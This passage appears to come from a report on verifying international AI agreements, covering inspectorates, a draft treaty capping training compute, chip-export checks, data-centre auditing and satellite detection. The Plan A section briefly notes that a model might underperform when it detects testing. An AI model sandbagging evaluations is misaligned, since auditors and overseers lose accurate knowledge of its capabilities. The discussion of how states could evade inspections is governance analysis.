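The main text grades three of the 24 as examples, one high, one medium and one low, and leaves the full analysis to an appendix. The one graded high is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day and labels each by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. A version for monitoring AI could collect model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without government or company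 permission.

The low grade goes to a physical inventory. Nuclear facilities must give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, and data centres could likewise list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Counting chips is not especially difficult, but somebody has to be able to demand the list, and no international body can. (Voluntary reporting by developers gets the medium grade, since it needs only their consent.)

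Krawec grades the tools on how easy they would be to introduce, not on how much they would reveal. The public database is easy because it contains only what people have already published, but for the same reason it would rarely expose a secret training run by itself. The inventory would be much harder to get. It could show that 5,000 chips had gone missing, but not what the remaining chips were computing.

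### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil and Brundage give the idea qualified support. Wasil values the trusted information that inspectors provide but warns that enforcement depends on powerful states, which can veto penalties or leave an agreement. An AI agreement could still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

Brundage thinks an AI agency would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. It could check whether developers meet minimum safety standards that nearly everyone accepts, which would reassure each developer that its rivals were meeting them too. But he points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and the country was bombed anyway. He also expects a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but monitoring the largest thousand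 would be much harder, as would noticing that a company had quietly disabled a safety feature.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, would rather build a new inspectorate than give the IAEA another job. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did, and those inspectors relied far more on remote monitoring. The proposal has three layers:

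- a permanent network that watches electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer
- visits to the largest sites, some of them routine and others after an anomaly or a state's request
- challenge inspections that start automatically when the computing data look wrong, so that no government has to make an accusation

The automatic trigger is the most useful idea here because it deals with the main reason challenge inspections go unused. It would have to be accurate, though. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would face 520 false alarms a year. A trigger also can't force a government to let inspectors in, and a refusal would create the same problem as Iran has.

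Some critics worry more about who controls the inspectors. An analysis of 128 arms-control agreements, also from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, scored each one for the power to inspect, the burden of compliance and the power to contest a finding. The first two scores tended to rise together, but the power to contest did not keep pace. Agreements with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection. In an AI agreement, most countries could end up able to join and file complaints, while the few with the most computing power decide what counts as a violation.

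Counting a treaty's clauses can't show how it works in practice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this method, yet it puts the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and doesn't subject the other countries' arsenals to the same scrutiny. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. A right of appeal would make an AI inspectorate fairer and perhaps more durable, but it could also cause long delays. Letting inspectors in before hearing objections would avoid most of the delays.

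### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because uranium can't be in two places, so if someone takes 25 kg from a store, the store is 25 kg short. But copying the parameters of Wren, Larkmoor's assistant, leaves the server's contents unchanged and every seal intact. An inspectorate could therefore keep accounts of chips but not of models. Brundage expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear material because the supply chain depends on so few companies, such as the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML.

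AI inspectors would also lack a simple measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can tell a dangerous model from a safe one in a way that all experts would accept. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, much as uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is.

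Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. This is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it may seem, because the OPCW already deals with a private chemical industry, which is partly why Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer it as a model. Hiring may be a bigger obstacle. They put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies, so an inspectorate would struggle to keep people who understand what they are inspecting.

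Rules for AI would also become outdated much faster. The chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have barely changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took four years, from 1993 to 1997, to produce the Additional Protocol. At the current pace, the time horizon of frontier models would double 13 times in that period.

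An AI treaty could partly avoid this problem by defining inspectors' right of access and letting them update their own tests. The IAEA already revises its inspection plan for each country without a new treaty. Countries would still be slow to accept new rights of access. In 2024, 27 years after the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, 45 of the 182 countries with full safeguards agreements had not brought it into force.

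## A draft treaty with its own AI inspectorate

No government has yet signed an AI treaty with inspectors, but researchers have drafted some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

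### Two countries decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. It would act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto. Other countries could raise complaints, request inspections and suggest amendments, but they couldn't vote.

The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work of collecting declarations, keeping registers of chips and coordinating inspections. The Council appoints the CTB's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall her. If waiting would be dangerous, she can change the agreement's thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

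The CTB would be less independent than the IAEA. American and Chinese inspectors would approve the larger training runs themselves, and the CTB would have to give both governments everything it learns. The two governments would also keep watching each other with satellites and spies. An earlier version of the draft had a 15-member council that could approve an inspection by majority vote. The newer design is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but it gives other countries much less say.

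### What the draft bans and what it monitors

The limits on training are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The limit on chips is measured in H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
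| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The cap is below the training compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models. The CTB could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

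Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Each government has 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. To move chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the CTB's approval. Inspectors continuously check what the chips are doing. If the inspectors can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

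The rules for the middle band make it easy to obstruct a rival's research. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about 12 days. The university would have to submit all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for both an American and a Chinese inspector to sign off. Either inspector can refuse, and there is no deadline for a decision.

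A cap on operations would not work for long by itself, because the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today, and the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to keep pace. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so officials could watch many of them, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

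### One suspected breach, step by step

Suppose Larkmoor's home country has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. The country has left 1,000 H100s out of its register, and Larkmoor is secretly using them to train a successor to Wren. The run will pass 10^24 FLOP after 11.7 days. On the day it starts, a technician reports it to a neighbouring government. The technician has some protection because members must offer whistleblowers asylum and may not punish them or enforce secrecy clauses against them.

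The neighbour can request an inspection at once or ask for an explanation first.

| Step | Deadline | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour shares the tip | None | Its spies may want to protect the source |
| The home country acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | It ignores the complaint |
| It explains itself | 5 days | It gives a vague answer |
| The Council approves an inspection | None | The United States or China objects |
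| Both sides accept the inspectors | None of its own | The home country rejects names |
| The inspectors get in | 24 hours after the Council's decision | The home country refuses entry or deletes files |
| The inspectors report | None | Officials dispute which secrets are relevant |
| The Council rules on the breach | None | The United States or China objects |
| The Council chooses a response | None | Its members disagree, or the home country refuses to comply |

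If the neighbour waits five days for an explanation and the Council then decides within a day, the inspectors enter on the seventh day, when the run is about 60% complete. If the argument lasted another five days, the run would finish. With 10,000 chips, Larkmoor would pass the cap in 28 hours, before its government had to acknowledge the complaint.

Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they consider dangerous, partly to leave a margin, so passing it would not in itself be a catastrophe. The 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a low cap gives slow inspectors far more time than a cap near the frontier would.

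The Council's veto is a more serious weakness. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft requires every Council member to agree to a challenge inspection, including any member under suspicion. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. Even if no member vetoes, a country has to accept only 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

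However, neither country could veto an attack. Any member with "credible evidence" of a serious breach may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Unless the matter is urgent, it should try measures such as sanctions first. It should also state its aims publicly and stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

China could thus veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American missile strike on it. The Council would review the strike afterwards, and the United States could veto any finding against itself. The threat of a strike gives a suspected state a strong reason to let inspectors in, but a mistaken report could lead two nuclear powers into war. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that writing the threat down makes it clearer and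 lets the agreement limit it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains *G* from an undetected breach and loses *L* from a detected one, and the chance of detection is *p*. On average, cheating brings it (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, the chance of detection must exceed 10/30, or one in three.

Inspectors can achieve this with imperfect methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests combining several so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Three independent methods that each had a 15% chance of catching the breach would together have a 39% chance. Real methods are not fully independent, because a good hiding place may defeat several at once.

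Late detection weakens deterrence because it lets the cheater keep more of what it gained from the breach, which reduces its net loss if caught, *L*. If a delay reduces *L* from 20 to 5, the chance of detection must exceed two in three to deter cheating. A cheater that has already finished a powerful model and hidden a copy may gain more than it loses even when caught. *L* is then negative, and no chance of detection is high enough to deter it.

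The formula also assumes that rivals always carry out the penalty. If they do so with probability *q*, and a cheater who is caught but not punished keeps the full gain, the condition becomes *pq* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the first example, the required chance of detection doubles to two in three if rivals follow through half the time. If they follow through less than a third of the time, even certain detection won't deter the breach.

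Rivals may well hesitate to attack each other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the threat behind Plan A, another proposed deal between the United States and China. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would do certain and immediate economic damage, and a few days of deliberation might be too long. Scher and colleagues' draft does not deliberately expose both sides in this way, but a president deciding whether to bomb a Chinese data centre would have at least as much reason to hesitate.

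*G* is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what a leader believes. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in building it, but one who expects it to bring permanent dominance might put *G* at 1,000. With *L* still at 20, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 98%. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign only when their leaders believe superintelligence would kill everyone, but the agreement would also have to last under those leaders' successors.

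### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover nearly everyone.

The draft makes staying out unattractive. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, although the coalition could end that access. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

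Countries that never signed could also face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. They would also object that two countries with most of the world's AI power were forbidding others to acquire it, much as India has objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

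A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. If it sat on the Council, the draft would not suspend its veto during the notice period.

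Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and accepted sanctions to keep its weapons. They suggest stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such chips would make leaving the treaty much harder, but they would also let a rival switch off a country's AI during an unrelated dispute.

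### Inspectors who learn too much

An inspector who reads Larkmoor's training code to check for banned methods also learns its trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who has seen what, and forbids inspectors from taking data away. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though other members might think this unfair.

These protections don't keep information from the two leading powers. A challenge inspection team should tell the Council only what is relevant, but the CTB must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. So a French or Korean company would have to trust that neither government would pass its methods to a competitor. Letting the CTB withhold commercial details would help smaller members, but the two powers might then suspect it of hiding a breach.

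### The case for a ban and its costs

Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are not based on past cases. Still, even a much smaller chance of extinction would justify considerable expense if the treaty reduced it.

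The agreement would cause large losses. It would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and the world would miss any advances in medicine or science that more capable general models might have brought. Existing models and specialised research would continue, so the losses would be smaller than under a complete ban on AI, but they would grow every year.

Under a treaty, the United States would also give up its lead in AI. Reaching superintelligence six months earlier is worth nothing if nobody can control it. But if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, the country might have given up real economic and military advantages for little.

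Authoritarian governments could misuse a system that concentrates computers, monitors training and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence they could control, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This argument is strongest if such control is fairly likely. However, their main case for a halt assumes that it is unlikely, and if so, the surveillance does definite harm while the dictatorship it is meant to prevent is improbable anyway. Narrow legal powers and public reporting would reduce the harm, but the draft leaves most such safeguards to each government.

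The draft is also dated. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. The time horizon of frontier models is now growing about tenfold a year, so inspectors would probably also have to check what finished models are doing. Scher and colleagues expected this to be harder and more invasive.

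They accept that no government is ready to sign. They propose starting with hotlines, voluntary declarations and advance notice of large training runs, which would be useful even if the full agreement never followed.

### Plan A: keep training, but audit it

Other researchers want inspectors without a long ban on training. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. The nonprofit's *AI 2040* recommends this proposal, Plan A, in the form of a scenario.

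Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes a plan in which the United States and China would find existing chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would then continue training models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on safety.

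| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed up to a rising limit on capability |
| Research on better methods | Restricted | Allowed, but companies must publish it |
| Computing power | Monitored, with possible limits on new chips | About 100 times as much by 2033 |
| Length of the delay | Until superintelligence is safe, possibly decades | Until about 2040 |
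| Last resort | Sabotage or military strikes | Each side destroys the other's data centres |

The shorter delay addresses a weakness in a ban that might need to last for decades, which is that arms agreements can end sooner. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived only a few years, and that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Hidden computers are another reason not to wait too long, because a secret project could eventually use them to produce a dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade.

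Plan A's build-up of computing capacity would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, though, because once AI can improve itself, more computers let it do so faster. Forethought estimates that the build-up would make this process about 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A year of rapid progress would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second, too fast for any inspection to keep up with. Forethought would rather ban new computing capacity at first and let software improve slowly, because governments can add computers later more easily than they can destroy them. It still supports the basic idea of a negotiated slowdown.

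*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off by using up political support and the leader's head start, but its author thinks that even a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone over a new training method. The critic also fears that governments could read most of what people ask AI to do. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the plan could work with much more AI use kept private. Scher and colleagues set out a dispute procedure, but because each side has a veto, a serious dispute would probably still end with the two presidents bargaining by telephone.

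Plan A also demands much more of its auditors than a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors can enforce by counting operations. To enforce Plan A's limit on capability, they have to establish what each model can do, and a model might perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. The limit rises only when both governments agree, so inspectors could take months over this, but one disputed test result could then hold up AI development in both countries.

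## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centres

A treaty that limits training works only if inspectors can find the chips and tell roughly what they are computing. The closest existing system is US export control, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to work out whether exported chips stay where the buyer promised to keep them.

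### Ten checks on an exported chip

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten checks that could start within about a year. The first six in the table show where a chip is, the next two show who bought it, and the last two show what the buyer does with it.

| Check | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing sales and shipping papers | Close to existing practice | Low | Low |
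| Site visits | In use | High | High |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Close to existing practice | Medium | Medium, during set-up |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Close to existing practice | Medium | Medium |
| Asking for random chips back at short notice | New | High | Medium |
| Timing a chip's reply to a server | New | High | Low |
| Thorough checks on buyers and their owners | In use | Medium | Low |
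| Outside audits of those buyer checks | Close to existing practice | Medium | Low |
| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Close to existing practice | Low | Low |
| Auditing how much computing each cloud customer gets | New | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. The two new checks rated "high" have not yet been used at scale, so their ratings are predictions.

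On a **site visit**, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the company's records. This takes a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for risky exports. Visits can also fail. A 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server builder Super Micro of faking an inspection of equipment that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines work and verify the identity of the people showing them round.

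An auditor can tour a data centre by video instead of travelling there, but video is easier to fake than an in-person visit, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. The auditor can make faking harder by giving staff unexpected instructions during the tour.

In a **return request**, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would disrupt the owner's work very little. Staff at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 export-controlled chips already replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

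BIS could detect a large diversion of chips by asking the buyer to produce a small random sample. If the buyer has secretly passed on 10% of its chips, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because 1 − 0.9^29 is about 0.95. If the buyer has passed on only 1%, the sample must include about 300 chips to give the same chance. BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners.

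A **location check** uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies the chip. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 1,000 km. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, since a busy network also causes delays.

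Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, though Avellar and Grunewald report no error rate for it. Nvidia is developing its own version, which should appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The check would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the cost at less than $1 million over several years, although both estimates cite the same earlier report. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s at $30,000 each.

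Location checks can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable adversary could interfere with the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running the checks continuously and using video or site visits to investigate unusual results.

A customer can also rent chips in another country without moving them, which is why **cloud audits** matter. The cloud company would calculate each customer's total as follows:

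operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days to train a model. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that peak, the training run uses about 1.04 × 10^24 operations, just over the training cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the cloud company would report only twice a year, so the run could have ended months before an official saw the total. Cloud companies would also have to share records, because a customer might use several of them.

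### What American law requires

In July 2026, US export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access. IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse. Reporting would be voluntary, so it would not amount to an audit.

Congress is closer to a law on tracking chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to tell whether someone has diverted them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on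 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House's bill includes all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as alternatives. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose among the options and gave it up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that this version called for "periodic" inspections but did not require them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest company would have time to prepare. The objection is sound,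 though Rehman has no legal background and the final text may differ. Commerce could address it by requiring surprise inspections in its rules.

The industry questions whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is fair to call a system covering millions of chips untested.

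BIS would also struggle to enforce the law. Avellar and Grunewald say its budget is small and its technology outdated, and they think the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. They want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists. If exporters hired these auditors, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as those in the White House accord. American law applies to foreign companies that resell the chips, but BIS usually needs help from their governments to see company records or enter buildings.

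Avellar and Grunewald hope that export checks will also test methods for a future treaty. The technology might work for a treaty, but the politics are different. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American export rules don't let China check chips in the United States, and they don't cover chips that China makes for itself. A treaty would need checks that both sides could carry out, with timing servers that neither controlled alone.

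### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how inspectors could check what a data centre's chips are computing without exposing a company's secrets.

Suppose Larkmoor declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and gives inspectors a list of the jobs it ran in March. The inspectors first compare the chips with a register that tracks each one from manufacture to destruction. They must then establish that the listed jobs are genuine and that Larkmoor has left nothing out.

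**Rerunning a sample** tests whether the listed jobs are genuine. Larkmoor saves its training records at regular intervals, and the inspectors repeat random segments to check that they get roughly the same result. Suppose a run of 10^24 operations has 10,000 equal segments, and 1% of them are false. Repeating 300 segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. The repeats need 3% of the original computing, which 1,000 chips at 40% use could finish in about 21 hours.

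Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a "trusted cluster". The inspectors supply and secure its chips, while the country under inspection controls what information leaves the building. Researchers still need better ways to detect records fabricated to pass the test.

**Compute accounting** is a way to find jobs missing from the list. At 40% use, 10,000 chips can perform 1.07 × 10^25 operations in March. If Larkmoor's listed jobs add up to 9 × 10^24, about 1.7 × 10^24 is unexplained, which is more than the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. But if the chips averaged 34% use, almost nothing is unexplained.

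Power meters can help settle this because chips draw more power when they are busy, but the meters would have to be very accurate. A run of 10^24 operations is about 9% of a month's capacity for 10,000 chips, but less than 1% for 100,000. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

**Network monitors** record samples of the data that passes between servers, so inspectors can check whether the traffic matches the listed jobs. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips, and inspectors would need either unencrypted data or the decryption key. Covering every data-centre chip could take millions of devices.

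The best trial result so far comes from software that classifies jobs by their power use, network traffic and similar signals. It distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari. The trial used cloud systems whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to mislead it. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary jobs, a data centre running 10,000 of them a month would have 500 false alarms a month. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

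**On-chip mechanisms** could give the clearest view of a chip's work, because the chip itself would record it. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are designed for debugging and are not secure against tampering. The H100 can also produce signed evidence about a job, but at the time of Ansari's review this worked for only one chip at a time, and frontier training uses thousands.

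Security is the main obstacle to on-chip checks. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that suitable mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began now, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034.

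Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related measures by readiness. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Site inspections; cloud companies' records; rough power monitoring; job classification with a cooperative operator |
| Near term | Chip registers; location checks by software; job classification that resists deception |
| Needs research | Secure on-chip counters; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; hardware off-switches |
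| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments give cryptographic approval |

A treaty between rivals would depend most on the measures that still need research. Export checks can start with the first two groups, because such checks can be useful even if they only make smuggling more expensive.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so governments could introduce them sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so hiding a large violation could require many people to stay silent. That number may fall as AI does more of the work.

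### Chips without a known location

Inspectors can only check the data centres they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete the public record is.

| | Number of chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| In a facility that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

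Most of the others are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so a more thorough search would find more than 15%. The 4.5 million chips without a specific owner include about 1.1 million attributed to China and many that belong to smaller known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips are truly unaccounted for, which would still be enough for a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

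Satellites can find the largest sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

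The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single open analysis with a very small sample. Its image classifier found every sampled data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four sites, the true detection rate for small data centres could be as high as 53%. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower than 10. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images.

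Concealment would make detection less reliable for data centres of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a country has no undeclared data centre.

High power use doesn't prove that a site is training AI, either. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Conversely, a training run can use much less than 10 megawatts. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, more than half of Scher and colleagues' cap. Its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 0.15 megawatts.

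### How much time inspectors have

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, reaches 10^24 operations in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. The table gives the time a secret run would need with other numbers of chips and other limits.

| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
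| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cover most of this range. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24, another proposal sets it at 10^25, and two others set it at 10^27.

The lower the compute threshold, the faster inspectors must find a site. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that inspectors can reliably find by satellite, could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. Monthly satellite checks would often miss the whole run, so inspectors would have to find the chips before it began. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need eight years, and inspectors would have several chances to find it even if they searched only once a year.

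The higher limit, though, lacks the safety margin in Scher and colleagues' draft. If the danger began at 10^26, a limit of 10^24 would give inspectors about nine months to stop a site with 10,000 chips after it broke the limit. With a limit of 10^27, the developer could reach the dangerous level without breaking any rule.

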